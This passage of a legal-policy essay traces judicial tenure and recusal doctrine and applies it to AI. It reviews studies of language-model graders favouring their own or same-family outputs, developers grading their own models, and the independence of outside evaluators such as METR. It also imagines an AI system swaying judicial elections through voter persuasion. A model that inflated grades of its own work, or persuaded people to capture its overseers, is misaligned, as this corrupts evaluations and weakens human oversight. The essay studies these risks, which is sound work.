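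The two judges appealed, and the full Federal Circuit agreed to hear the case. In late October, Ricketts (2026) wrote in *Quick Take* that oral argument was less than two months away. Members of Congress who support the judges argue that *Slaughter* does not control the case, because it concerned principal officers and immigration judges are at most inferior officers (Office of Senator Van Hollen, *Federal Workforce Caucus Co-Chairs File Amicus Brief Defending Civil Service Protections*).

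The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could still take powers back from agencies or require a supermajority vote before a commission acts. A supermajority rule could give the minority party's commissioners a veto, but only if the minority's seats were filled. The dismissals left the five-member FTC with two commissioners, both Republicans.

### The dismissals of immigration judges

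Immigration judges decide whether the government may deport people and whether to grant them asylum. They work for the Justice Department, so the government is both a party to every case and the judge's employer.

TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) reports that 279 immigration judges resigned or lost their jobs in fiscal years 2025 and 2026. That equals 38 percent of the 735 serving at the end of fiscal 2024. During the Biden administration, an average of 5 percent left each year. By June 2026, judges were denying 94 percent of asylum claims.

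Replacing judges could produce such a rise in denials even if no individual judge became stricter. TRAC, a research group that tracks immigration-court records, therefore also looked at the 130 judges who decided asylum cases throughout fiscal years 2021 to 2026. Three-quarters of them denied a larger share of claims in 2026 than in 2021, and the increase averaged 33 percentage points.

Judges' fear for their jobs could explain this, but so could other things. Grant rates had already fallen from over 50 percent to 32 percent under Biden, before the mass dismissals. TRAC notes that policy, the mix of cases and whether applicants are in detention also affect the results. Also, if the department tended to dismiss judges who kept granting asylum, those who remained would disproportionately be judges who had become stricter for other reasons. A better test would compare judges at greater and lesser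 risk of dismissal hearing similar cases at the same time.

The agency that runs these courts describes the changes very differently. It said it had hired more than 300 permanent immigration judges in fiscal 2026 and completed a record number of cases, and it credited its workforce with helping to restore impartiality (EOIR, 2026).

Lawsuits over the dismissals continue. In one, the Justice Department argued that a former judge had been an at-will employee, whom it could dismiss without cause (Briseño, 2026, *DOJ Says Immigration Judge Isn't Shielded From Removal*). In another, a dismissed judge claims that the department fired her for taking a photo with the singer Joan Baez (Foretek, 2026, *Fired Immigration Judge's Bias Suit Can Proceed*). Jackler and Jaroch received no reason. When an employer gives no reasons, the remaining judges have to guess what could get them fired, and they may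 avoid more than their employer intended.

### The accountability objection

The majority in *Slaughter* makes a serious case against tenure. If the president controls the officials who exercise his power, voters know whom to blame when those officials use it badly. The majority also argues that officials he cannot dismiss remain subject to politics, because they become more dependent on Congress. Cameron's rule that independence is always relative to a named actor supports this point.

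The old FTC statute still held commissioners accountable. It let the president remove them for neglecting their work or abusing their office, but not merely because he disliked their decisions.

Voters are also poorly placed to supervise individual cases, because few will know whether an agency treated one company or one asylum seeker fairly, though they may notice that it has become too harsh or too lenient overall. The studies of judicial elections suggest that voters respond to the few cases they hear about. The person who can dismiss an agency's judges is often also in charge of the people prosecuting the case. A losing party can usually appeal to an Article III court, but those courts tend to defer to an agency's findings of fact.

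The accountability argument therefore seems strong for officials who write general rules but much weaker for those who decide particular cases. The FTC does both, so each side in *Slaughter* could describe a real danger.

### When the party is an AI system

Tenure still helps protect judges from a developer that applies pressure through political allies. Suppose the FTC accuses an AI company of deceiving customers about its chatbot and hears the case in-house. Since *Slaughter*, the president can dismiss every commissioner, so the company needs to win over only him. The president's support would be worth much less before an Article III judge, whom the president can't dismiss. Outside evaluators who depend on a developer for pay and access are in the same position as the commissioners, because the developer can withdraw both.

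Elected judges are also vulnerable because an AI system can talk to their voters. The persuasive effects that Hackenburg and colleagues measured mostly faded within months, but an election has a known date, so a campaign could come just before it. Suppose 13 percent of registered voters take part, as in Mexico, and a judge leads her only opponent by 4 points. She would lose if slightly more than 2 percent of those voting switched sides, which is about one registered voter in 385. A system that could do this could influence the judge without contacting her, as long as she knew it was possible.

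Tenure makes it safer for a threatened judge to rule as she thinks the law requires. It doesn't help a judge whom the AI system sincerely persuades, just as it didn't help the newspaper judge, because persuasion changes what she thinks the law requires.

A long term might even make persuasion easier. A judge who serves for thirty years leaves a large public record, from which an AI system could learn which arguments work on her. A single term of perhaps six years would limit that record, although her earlier writing might still reveal a lot. She would also return to the job market afterwards, and AI developers may be the employers most interested in someone who has judged AI systems. A short term would therefore need a generous pension, or a ban on working for the companies she had judged.

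## Recusal and the rule against judging one's own cause

A judge with secure tenure may still own shares in one of the parties or be married to its chief executive. She then has a reason to prefer one result even if nobody puts pressure on her. The usual remedy is for her to recuse herself, so that another judge takes the case.

The principle behind recusal is *nemo iudex in causa sua*, Latin for "no one should be judge in his own cause". Orth (2023) traces it to the *Corpus Juris Civilis*, a compilation of Roman law. *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa* (Vermeule, 2012) attacks the principle but quotes Thomas Hobbes's reasons for it. Hobbes thought that people act for their own benefit, so a man will judge his own dispute badly. Even if he would judge it well, Hobbes argued, fairness would require letting his opponent be a judge too. Hobbes applied the same reasoning to an outsider who would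 gain profit, honour or pleasure from one side's victory, and called that gain "an unavoidable bribe, yet a bribe".

Take Care's *Trump's Innocence and the Rule of Law* (2017), a post about President Trump's dismissal of the FBI director, adds that an official who shuts down an investigation of himself may be innocent, but other people have little reason to believe it.

Courts now disqualify judges on three main grounds:

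- a financial interest in the outcome
- a personal relationship with a party, or an earlier role in the case
- an appearance of bias, which in US federal courts means that someone might reasonably question the judge's impartiality

Opinions that a judge forms during the case are not normally grounds for disqualification. By the end of a trial she may think very badly of the defendant, but she got that opinion from the evidence. In *Liteky v. United States* (1994), the US Supreme Court held that disqualifying bias generally has to come from a source outside the proceedings.

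### Financial interests

In *Dr Bonham's Case* (1610), a college of physicians had statutory power to fine or imprison unlicensed physicians. Chief Justice Coke objected that this made the college's censors "judges, ministers, and parties" at once. The college apparently received part of the fines, but Vermeule notes that the money presumably went to its treasury, not to the censors who judged the case. Coke's objection therefore covered an institution's interest as well as an individual's. It would also apply to many modern agencies that both investigate and decide cases, though courts generally tolerate them.

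*Dimes v Grand Junction Canal*, a mid-nineteenth-century English case, made the rule on judges' financial interests strict. Lord Cottenham, the Lord Chancellor, had upheld an order that stopped a solicitor named Dimes from interfering with a canal, and he turned out to own shares in the canal company. The House of Lords held that he should not have sat, although Lord Campbell said nobody could suppose that the shares had influenced him. In *When Should a Judge Not Be a Judge* (London Review of Books), the English judge Stephen Sedley explains that a holding of any size would have disqualified Cottenham.

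The US Supreme Court extended the principle from ownership to incentives in *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), a case it later summarised in *Caperton v. A. T. Massey Coal Co.* (2009). A village mayor tried people accused of possessing alcohol and received extra pay out of the fines only if he convicted them. The Court accepted that some mayors would ignore the $12 at stake in each case, but held the arrangement unconstitutional because it offered "a possible temptation to the average man as a judge". In *Ward v. Monroeville* (1972), the fines went only to the town, and the Court held that a mayor's responsibility for the town's finances was a sufficient temptation.

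But some interests are too small or too widely shared to require recusal. In *Aetna Life Insurance v. Lavoie* (1986), an Alabama justice had cast the deciding vote for punitive damages against an insurance company while he was the lead plaintiff in a nearly identical lawsuit. The Court held that he should not have sat. His colleagues might also have gained a little, as possible members of a class action against their own insurers, but the Court found their interest too remote to disqualify them.

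### Relationships, causes and earlier roles

In 1998 Lord Hoffmann was one of three law lords, out of five, who held that Britain could extradite Augusto Pinochet, the former Chilean dictator, to Spain. Amnesty International had presented arguments in the case as an intervener, an outside organisation that the court allows to take part. Hoffmann had no money at stake, but he chaired a trust that carried out Amnesty's charitable work in the UK, and his wife worked for Amnesty.

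In *Pinochet (No 2)*, a different panel of law lords set the judgment aside because of Hoffmann's active role in an organisation that had sided with the prosecutors. Most of them stressed that supporting a cause does not by itself disqualify a judge, but Lord Goff suggested that a strong commitment to one might sometimes be enough. Sedley warns in the London Review of Books that, if so, it would be hard to find a competent court for any controversial case.

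A judge's own past work can also disqualify her. In *In re Murchison* (1955), a judge questioned two witnesses in secret, charged them himself and then convicted them. The US Supreme Court set the convictions aside, reasoning that he could hardly free himself from what he had heard in the secret session. In *Williams v. Pennsylvania* (2016), Ronald Castille had approved seeking the death penalty for Williams as a prosecutor, and years later, as a state justice, he took part in a ruling on whether the execution could go ahead. The majority thought he was likely to be psychologically committed to his original decision. The dissenters did not answer that argument, according to the Federalist Society's *Williams v. Pennsylvania*. They relied instead on history, arguing that early American judges had to withdraw for a direct financial interest "and for nothing else".

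### *Caperton v. Massey*

In 2002 a West Virginia jury ordered the coal company A. T. Massey to pay Hugh Caperton and his companies $50 million. Before the appeal, the state held an election for its highest court. Don Blankenship, Massey's chairman and chief executive, supported a lawyer named Brent Benjamin against a sitting justice. Blankenship gave $1,000, the legal maximum, to Benjamin's campaign committee and almost $2.5 million to a political group that supported Benjamin. He also spent just over $500,000 directly on mailings and advertisements. In total, he spent three times as much as Benjamin's own committee and more than all of Benjamin's other supporters combined. Benjamin won by 382,036 votes to 334,301.

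If Blankenship and his company are treated as one party, the $3 million would have been worth spending as long as it raised the chance of overturning the judgment by more than 6 percentage points. No one alleged that he and Benjamin had a deal.

The court reversed the verdict by three votes to two, with Benjamin in the majority. Photographs then emerged showing another justice from the majority on holiday with Blankenship on the French Riviera while the case was pending. That justice withdrew, and so did a dissenter who had publicly criticised Blankenship's spending. Benjamin stayed, and the court reversed the verdict again by the same margin. He had refused three requests to step aside, saying each time that he found no bias in himself.

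In Caperton v. A.T. Massey Coal Co., the US Supreme Court held by five votes to four that Justice Brent Benjamin should have withdrawn from Massey's appeal. The Court accepted his account of his motives and did not decide whether he was actually biased. The majority reasoned that Massey's chief executive, Don Blankenship, had in effect chosen the judge in his own case. It looked at the size of Blankenship's contribution relative to the campaign's total, its apparent effect on the election result, and its timing, since everyone could foresee that the new justice would hear the appeal.

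In dissent, Chief Justice Roberts listed 40 questions he thought the majority had left open, and Justice Scalia predicted years of litigation over campaign accounts. The majority replied that its earlier disqualification rulings had not led to a large number of motions and that few cases would be as extreme.

The number of recusal motions, or the share that judges grant, would be a poor measure of how well the rule works. English judges who notice that they own shares in a party routinely pass the case to another judge without waiting for an objection, so a count of motions would miss these recusals. Lawyers may also hesitate to accuse a judge of bias who will decide their case if the motion fails.

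### Who decides whether a judge must withdraw

Benjamin ruled on the motions against himself. After his two colleagues withdrew, he also became acting chief justice and picked their replacements.

US federal judges rule on motions to disqualify them, and appeal courts review those rulings deferentially. According to Vermeule, the two standard justifications are that bringing in a second judge causes cost and delay, and that the first judge knows the case better. The second justification seems weak when the motion concerns the judge's finances or friendships, because she could put the facts in writing for a colleague. She also has the least reliable view of whether they have influenced her. The *Caperton* majority made much the same point, that a judge may misread her own motives.

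Each US Supreme Court justice decides alone whether to recuse, and nobody can review the decision. The Court adopted a written code of conduct in November 2023, but the code created no body to enforce it. Nobody can fill in for a justice who withdraws, so a recusal leaves eight justices, who may tie. Letting the other justices decide whether a colleague must withdraw might raise constitutional problems. Orth, in the *North Carolina Law Review*, concludes that a court lacks the authority to disqualify one of its sitting justices, even if that justice refers the question to it.

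A judge can also withdraw too readily. Counsel's *When Should Judge Not Be Judge* warns English judges against taking "the line of least resistance", because a party who can remove a judge merely by objecting can partly choose its court. Having another judge decide on recusal would help with both problems, since she would have less reason to protect her colleague's reputation or to give up the case to avoid an argument.

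### The rule of necessity

Sometimes every available judge has the same interest in a case. Under the rule of necessity, an interested judge may then hear it if nobody else could. *The Rule of Necessity* (Bayer, 2007) explains the rule and quotes a federal appeal court's summary of it: "where all are disqualified, none are disqualified."

The leading example of judges deciding a case in which they have a stake is *United States v. Will* (1980), in which federal judges claimed that Congress had unconstitutionally reduced their pay. The Supreme Court decided the case even though the outcome affected the pay of federal judges generally, including those deciding it.

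Vermeule doubts that this was necessary. Federal courts decline to hear cases for many other reasons, and they could have left the judges to seek help from Congress. The one defence he finds plausible is that judges' salaries are protected for the public's benefit. If no court could hear such a case, Congress could cut the pay of judges it disliked, and the constitutional guarantee would offer little protection.

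Necessity can also arise from judges' ordinary investments. In 1980 Sedley argued an appeal against Shell and BP over lead in petrol. He recalls in the London Review of Books that the court's registrar could not find three judges without shares in either company, and that the appeal went ahead before two judges who owned shares and one who did not.

### Vermeule's argument against the principle

Vermeule thinks *nemo iudex* is only a reminder that impartiality is sometimes valuable, and that lawyers are wrong to treat it as a foundation of the legal system.

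1. **On some questions, nobody is impartial.** Someone must have the last word on how far the power of the courts extends. If judges have it, they decide the limits of their own power, and if legislators have it, they decide the limits of theirs. Even where an impartial body is possible in theory, politicians may not let it survive. In 2011 Arizona's governor and state senate removed the chair of an independent commission that drew electoral districts.

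2. **Where an impartial judge is available, using her may cost too much.** Local tennis tournaments often let players call their own lines in the early rounds because referees are expensive. An outsider may also know less than the person with a stake. She may gain power over the body she judges, which is why the framers of the US Constitution did not let the states pay members of Congress. And a person with no stake may have too little motivation to act at all.

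3. **Other safeguards can limit self-dealing.** Each house of Congress may expel its own members, which a majority could abuse to get rid of its opponents. The framers left the power with each house but required a two-thirds vote.

4. **So it is never enough to point out that someone is judging her own cause.** A critic must also show that the conflict is avoidable and that avoiding it would do more good than harm.

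The first step is hard to dispute, and the fourth follows if the others hold. But the second relies on a comparison of risks that Vermeule admits is impressionistic. Turley (2015) criticises this in a review of Vermeule's later book on constitutional risk, complaining that Vermeule neither defines the competing risks nor says how to weigh them, which invites subjective or biased judgments.

That criticism is particularly serious here, because the person weighing the risks may be the one with the interest. Benjamin could have told himself that his knowledge of the case was valuable and that a replacement would cause delay. A fixed rule such as the one in *Dimes* prevents him from weighing such reasons. Vermeule could rightly reply that whoever writes the rule may have an interest too, but someone who writes a general rule about shareholdings usually does not know which future case it will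 affect.

Most of Vermeule's examples also concern institutions that are difficult to replace, such as Congress or the whole federal judiciary. A trial judge who owns shares in a party usually has colleagues who do not, and one of them can easily take over, so she should withdraw under Vermeule's own test. His argument shows that the principle has limits, but it gives little reason to relax ordinary recusal.

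### When the party is an AI system

Suppose a judge owns $5,000 of shares in an AI developer whose chatbot has allegedly harmed a user. Under *Dimes* she must withdraw. The rule applies even if the chatbot is faster and more persuasive than any lawyer. Her shares appear in her financial records, and another judge probably owns none. Indirect holdings are less clear, because many pension funds own shares in large technology companies that own stakes in some AI developers. Courts would probably treat a tiny interest of that kind as too remote to require withdrawal, as they did in *Lavoie*.

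Suppose instead that the judge owns no shares but relies on the chatbot every day to summarise documents, check her reasoning and plan her week. None of the established grounds for recusal clearly covers her. She might lose a useful tool if the developer lost the case, but so might millions of others. She has no relative or friend at the company and has played no earlier part in the case. The appearance of bias comes closest to applying, but she probably relies on her phone every day too, and few people would expect her to withdraw from a case against its maker.

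The comparison with a phone is imperfect, because a phone does not discuss a judge's reasoning with her. Her trust in the developer's product also comes from outside the proceedings, which is where courts should look for bias under *Liteky*. A court could therefore treat heavy reliance on the product as a ground for recusal. But the judge herself would usually decide whether that ground applied, and participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments were poor at noticing when their partner misled them.

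The reasoning in *Lavoie* also applies poorly to persuasion. A financial interest often shrinks when more people share it, because each gets a smaller part of the money. But if a chatbot has made a judge more sympathetic to its developer, her sympathy does not weaken because all her colleagues use the chatbot too.

Extending the rule to judges who use the system would create a different problem as use spread. A court of 20 judges sitting in panels of three can form 1,140 panels if nobody uses the system. If 12 judges use it and must withdraw, 56 panels remain. If 17 use it, only one panel remains, and the developer knows whom to influence. If 18 use it, the court cannot form a panel without a user, and the rule of necessity allows users to sit. A strict recusal rule would therefore make it easier at first to target particular judges, and would later stop protecting against influence across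 the whole pool.

The few judges who had never used the system might also be unrepresentative of judges generally. In 1969 an English judge let defence lawyers question potential jurors about the notorious Kray twins, who were facing a second murder trial. The 12 jurors chosen apparently never read a newspaper or watched television news. Judges who avoid a popular AI system may know little about it, or may avoid it because they already distrust its developer.

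A developer could also exploit the rule by giving free access to judges it expected to rule against it and then asking them to withdraw. The US Supreme Court addressed a cruder version of this tactic in *Mayberry v. Pennsylvania* (1971). It held that a defendant who had viciously insulted his trial judge should face a different judge on the resulting contempt charge. But it added that not every attack disqualifies a judge, since otherwise defendants could get a new judge by insulting the current one.

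A narrower rule would avoid most of these difficulties. It could require a judge to withdraw if she had asked the developer's system about the case itself. Fewer judges will have done that, and a judge's chat history could confirm it. The rule would not address her general trust in the system. Vermeule's third step is more useful than recusal for that problem. If no disinterested judge exists, the court can change something else about how it decides, such as the number of votes needed to rule for the developer.

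## AI systems that evaluate themselves or each other

A judge who withdraws needs a colleague to replace her. When the party is an AI system, the replacement may be another AI system, because researchers and developers now use language models to grade the output of language models. The rule against judging one's own cause then applies in four situations:

- a model grades its own output
- a model grades a sibling or successor from the same developer
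- a developer grades its own model
- an outside evaluator grades a model while depending on its developer for access or money

Developers and outside evaluators have ordinary interests, such as profit and reputation. A language model owns no shares, and *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?* (Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse, 2026) points out that AI judges do not hope for promotion or need to maintain a professional reputation. Secure tenure would therefore not make them more impartial. If a model favours its own work, the cause is probably its training, and researchers have to look for the bias in its scores.

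### How researchers measure self-preference

To use a model as a grader, an evaluator gives it a question, one or more answers, and instructions, often with a list of criteria. The model returns a score, a choice between two answers, or a ranking. Developers also use these grades to train new models, so a grader's bias can affect how those models behave.

Self-preference is a model's tendency to score its own output above equally good output from others. In the usual test, a blind pairwise comparison, the model chooses the better of two unlabeled answers, one its own and one from another source. Researchers run each comparison twice, reversing the order of the answers, because the order alone often changes the choice.

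A model that usually chooses its own answers may do so because they are better. Researchers therefore need a separate reference measure of quality, such as human labels, the votes of unrelated models, or the correct answer to a maths problem. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracts the reference score from the score the model gives itself. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) calls self-preference legitimate when the reference judges also prefer the model's answer, and illegitimate when they prefer the other answer.

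A model that deserves to win 70 of its 100 comparisons might vote for itself in 63 of those 70 and in 15 of the other 30. It would then cast 78 votes for itself, only eight more than it deserves, because the seven deserved wins it missed partly offset the 15 undeserved votes.

### The early result and its correction

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model on summaries of news articles. The models tended to prefer their own summaries, most strongly when the alternative was by a human. GPT-4 could pick out its own summaries with 73.5 percent accuracy. After being trained to recognise their own text, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 both exceeded 90 percent. The better a model was at recognising its own text, the more it preferred its own summaries.

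Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for quality, which would require reference labels, but they had some indirect evidence of bias. If GPT-4 preferred its own summaries to GPT-3.5's 70 percent of the time, and GPT-3.5 preferred its own 60 percent of the time, the two rates would add up to more than 100 percent, so the models could not both be right about every comparison. The actual rates for such pairs of models also added up to more than 100 percent.

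Later work found that the bias varied between models. *Play Favorites* (2025) estimated that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured themselves, two older Claude models hardly did, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own work.

A model may also vote for its own bad answer because it finds the question too hard to grade. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by replacing the model's losing answer with another model's losing answer to the same question. If the judge in the example above votes for the substitute in 13 of the 30 cases, only two of its 15 undeserved votes reflect a preference for its own work.

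Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies with this control, using 37,448 comparisons. The control accounted for 89.6 percent of the self-preference that the original methods would have shown. On the news summaries, GPT-4 chose its own inferior summaries almost half the time, but it chose other models' inferior summaries more often, by 18 percentage points on one set of articles and 23 on the other.

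That reversal may overstate the correction. The reference judge for the summaries was GPT-5, which comes from the same developer as GPT-4. If GPT-5 shares GPT-4's preferences, the GPT-4 summaries it marked as inferior may have been unusually bad. Some bias also remained after the control on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, where Llama 3.3 70B still favoured its own wrong answers by 23 points and Qwen2.5-72B by 19.

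Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the test. Ten models each chose 20 of 200 ready-made story elements and then scored one another's choices on a seven-point scale. Seven of the ten gave their own choices a higher average score. The researchers then controlled for the quality of the choices and the strictness of each judge. The remaining difference was 0.18 points across all ten models, and 0.003 when they excluded two models that gave nearly everything similar scores.

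Labels had a larger effect. Scores were about 0.4 points higher when the selection was labeled "your own selection" than when it was labeled "another language model", whoever had made it. Hiding authorship takes little effort, so evaluators should probably do it routinely.

### What newer models do

Hiding authorship does not always remove a model's bias in judging its own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 clinical questions from US physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without knowing who wrote them. The researchers compared the rank a model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it, so that a model would not score higher on this measure just for writing better answers.

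All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models did, by an average of 1.22 places out of a possible seven. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for the smaller Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which ranked its own answers about 1.7 on average while the others ranked them about 4.7. Removing the list of criteria made little difference. In simulated conversations with patients, the average bias was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 places.

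Random grading error is a poor explanation of Claude Opus 5's preference for its own answers. A judge that ranked at random would place its own answers at 4.5 on average. This could look like self-preference in the smaller Qwen model, because the other judges placed its answers at about 7. But they placed Opus's answers at about 2, so random ranking would have made Opus look biased against itself, and it instead favoured its own answers by 0.97 places.

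A model can be biased toward its own answers without recognizing that it wrote them. If its training leads it to recommend the wrong drug, it will probably also mark that recommendation as correct, much as a student would if she graded her exam against her own answers. Physicians had not finished checking the answers in the study, so it cannot show whether a model or its seven critics ranked them more accurately.

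Revealing the models' names weakened the bias slightly, by 0.09 places, which seems to conflict with Chae and colleagues' finding. The results may differ because a product name identifies a model's own work less clearly than the words "your own".

### Siblings, successors and human competitors

A model may also favour answers from other models by the same developer. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four families of models, each from one developer, in 9,312 comparisons where no model judged its own answers. A simple comparison made Qwen look biased toward its own family by 16 percentage points and Yi look unbiased, mostly because Qwen wrote better answers.

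The researchers then compared how different judges treated the same family's answers. All four judges favoured their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points (6.7 on average). In the subset with blind human labels, controlling for those labels barely changed the estimate, although the two labellers agreed on only 266 of 400 comparisons.

Familiarity may partly explain the bias. The judges could predict text from models in their own family more easily, word by word, than text from other families. Controlling for this difference reduced the estimated family effect by 61 percent, but the study did not vary predictability on its own, so it cannot show that familiarity causes the bias.

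There is less evidence on whether models favour their successors. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found that LLaVA-1.5-13B, a model that handles images and text, tended to favour later LLaVA models. A developer that uses its current model to test the next one could therefore unintentionally get inflated results. However, *Play Favorites* found no family bias in the Llama and Mistral models it tested.

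Evaluators can apply a form of recusal by excluding a judge model's scores for its own family. *Re-Search* (2026) used three judge models, found that each rated its own family 0.17 to 0.33 points higher than the other judges did, and then recalculated each model's score without the judge from its family. This works as long as enough unrelated judges remain. With one judge from each of four families, a comparison between two families leaves only two neutral judges, and those may still share errors.

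Excluding related models as judges may not protect a person in a dispute with a chatbot, because an AI judge from a different developer might also favor the chatbot. Ansari and colleagues describe earlier work in which AI judges preferred AI-written clinical answers to human ones, apparently because of their length and wording. Some long answers scored well even when researchers paired them with unrelated questions.

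### When developers grade their own models

A developer that tests its own model is judging its own cause, because a bad result could delay a profitable release. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the outside evaluator Apollo Research, warned in Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios* that a company in a race can easily "do motivated reasoning" and shorten its tests. His organisation would gain if developers used more outside evaluators, but his point still seems right.

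Developers also have evidence that nobody else has. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, so this evidence has to come from inside the companies.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index reported in September 2026 that the company's model Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. Anthropic noted that its own models made the ratings, which could inflate the figure if they give too much credit to work by Claude. It is less clear whether the company would benefit from a higher or lower figure, because a high one might impress investors but alarm regulators. Outside raters could score a random sample of the same work to find out how far the ratings depend on who makes them.

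METR has already checked another of Anthropic's self-assessments. In February 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models, with a section on automated research that relied partly on a survey about how people used them. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It thought the survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its small sample and framing. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* took account of changes METR expected Anthropic to make, but still criticised the survey.

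A developer may also write the standard that its model has to meet, and later revise it. There may be good reasons to revise a safety policy, but a court would not let a defendant rewrite the law before its trial. Anthropic promised in 2023 to define its fourth level of safety rules before it reached the third. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the company released a model under the third level in May 2025 without fully defining the fourth. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had superseded the promise and that its current policy did define the capabilities that would trigger the fourth level.

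### Who selects, pays and can dismiss an outside evaluator

An outside evaluator avoids these problems only if the developer has little power over her. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to its internal systems. Their access is broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

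NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, describes the terms of METR's access. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question. METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Other evaluators have less freedom. The biosecurity group SecureBio, which is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

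Anthropic chose METR to evaluate its Claude models. Evaluators may not own Anthropic shares or take funding from the company, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, so METR does not depend on Anthropic for money, but it does depend on Anthropic for access. Because the arrangement is voluntary, Anthropic could presumably end it after a harsh report, and METR would lose information it cannot get elsewhere.

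Anthropic has given METR employee-level access and compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks (UA.News, *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*). But the arrangement lacks the safeguards of bank supervision, where the regulator chooses the inspectors and the bank cannot send them away. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and points out that large banks get whole teams of examiners (Global Security Mag, *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*).

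OpenAI has promised a similar scheme. Its value will depend on the terms. Reuters reported earlier that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared the findings might reveal trade secrets.

Public rules could make evaluators more secure. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits, which makes it harder for a developer to stop being audited after a bad result. But if the developer can hire a new auditor every year, the auditor is in much the same position as a judge on a one-year renewable term. California's approach, a registry of auditors, can exclude incompetent or compromised firms, but it does not by itself stop a developer from choosing and paying the most lenient firm listed. It also gives whoever maintains the registry power over every auditor on it.

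The White House accord of September 2026, signed by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, provides for an external auditor. The accord is voluntary, so a company that replaced a critical auditor would risk embarrassment but no legal penalty. A public body could protect auditors better if it assigned them, paid them from a levy on developers, and alone could dismiss them.

### The objection that only AI can evaluate AI

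Human evaluators may be too slow. Ansari and colleagues call human review of thousands of scenarios across many models untenable. Their study used 13,760 AI judgments, most of them rankings of eight answers or conversations. A physician spending 15 minutes on each would need 3,440 hours. Tests also go out of date quickly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that evaluations designed to be challenging for years now reach their limits within months.

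AI judges could grade the full set while humans check a random sample, ideally without knowing the AI judges' scores. Ansari and colleagues calculated that about 119 paired observations would be enough to detect a small-to-medium bias in scores, which would take about 30 hours at 15 minutes each.

Skill is a harder problem, because a human check helps little if the human cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. For some tasks, a computer can check the answer without relying on anyone's opinion, by running code or comparing a solution with a known answer. For the rest, an evaluator can hide who wrote each answer and use AI judges built by unrelated developers, though this will not catch a mistake that all the judges share.

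The speed problem also depends partly on the developer, which decides when to release a model. METR's May review of Anthropic's February report covered only Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so it did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview. Requiring releases to wait for the evaluation would give human evaluators more time, but it would also delay useful products and give developers a reason to press for a quick and favourable review. Evaluators would therefore need even more protection from dismissal.

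## Separating investigators from adjudicators

The METR employees working inside Anthropic gather evidence about the company's models and also decide what it shows. Courts normally divide that work between one official who investigates and argues the case and another who took no part in the investigation and decides it. Lawyers call this the separation of functions, and it keeps a judge's earlier work on a case from biasing her decision.

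An investigator needs a theory early to decide which documents to request and whom to question. After months of work, she will tend to read new facts as support for it, and giving it up would mean admitting that she wasted much of her time. The US Supreme Court recognized this danger in *Williams v. Pennsylvania*, where a judge ruled on a case in which he had approved seeking the death penalty as a prosecutor.

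The investigator also knows things that are not in the record, such as an anonymous tip or a statement a witness later withdrew. The accused cannot answer evidence he doesn't know she has. She may also have a stake in winning, because a defeat reflects badly on her and her office.

The bias can also favour the party. An investigator who spends months with a company's staff may come to trust them and accept explanations that a stranger would question.

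### Full and internal separation

Under full separation, investigators and adjudicators work for different bodies. When the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, sues a company in federal court, it is only a party to the case, and the judge and jury do not work for it.

Under internal separation, one agency employs both investigators and adjudicators but keeps them apart. At the SEC, according to the Supreme Court's opinion in *SEC v. Jarkesy*, the Division of Enforcement prosecutes, while the Commission, or more often an administrative law judge acting for it, finds the facts. This is cheaper than running two bodies and lets specialists decide technical cases, but the prosecutor and the judge still have the same employer.

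In the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, Congress generally required agencies to separate their investigators from their adjudicators in formal hearings. In *Wong Yang Sung v. McGrath* (1950), the Supreme Court applied the Act to a deportation hearing run by an immigration inspector. He had not investigated that case, but his ordinary duties included investigating similar ones. According to Justia's summary, the Court thought a fundamental purpose of the Act was to stop one person from acting as both prosecutor and judge. Congress exempted deportation hearings from the Act later that year.

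### Section 554(d) step by step

The main rules are in section 554(d), which appears in the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act*.

1. **Scope.** Section 554 applies only when another statute requires the agency to decide a case on the record after a hearing. Many agency decisions fall outside it.
2. **Whoever hears the evidence makes the first decision.** The presiding official must write the initial or recommended decision herself unless she becomes unavailable. The agency therefore cannot hand the case to someone else because it disliked how the hearing went.
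3. **No private consultation on disputed facts.** She may consult someone about a fact in issue only if all parties have notice and a chance to take part.
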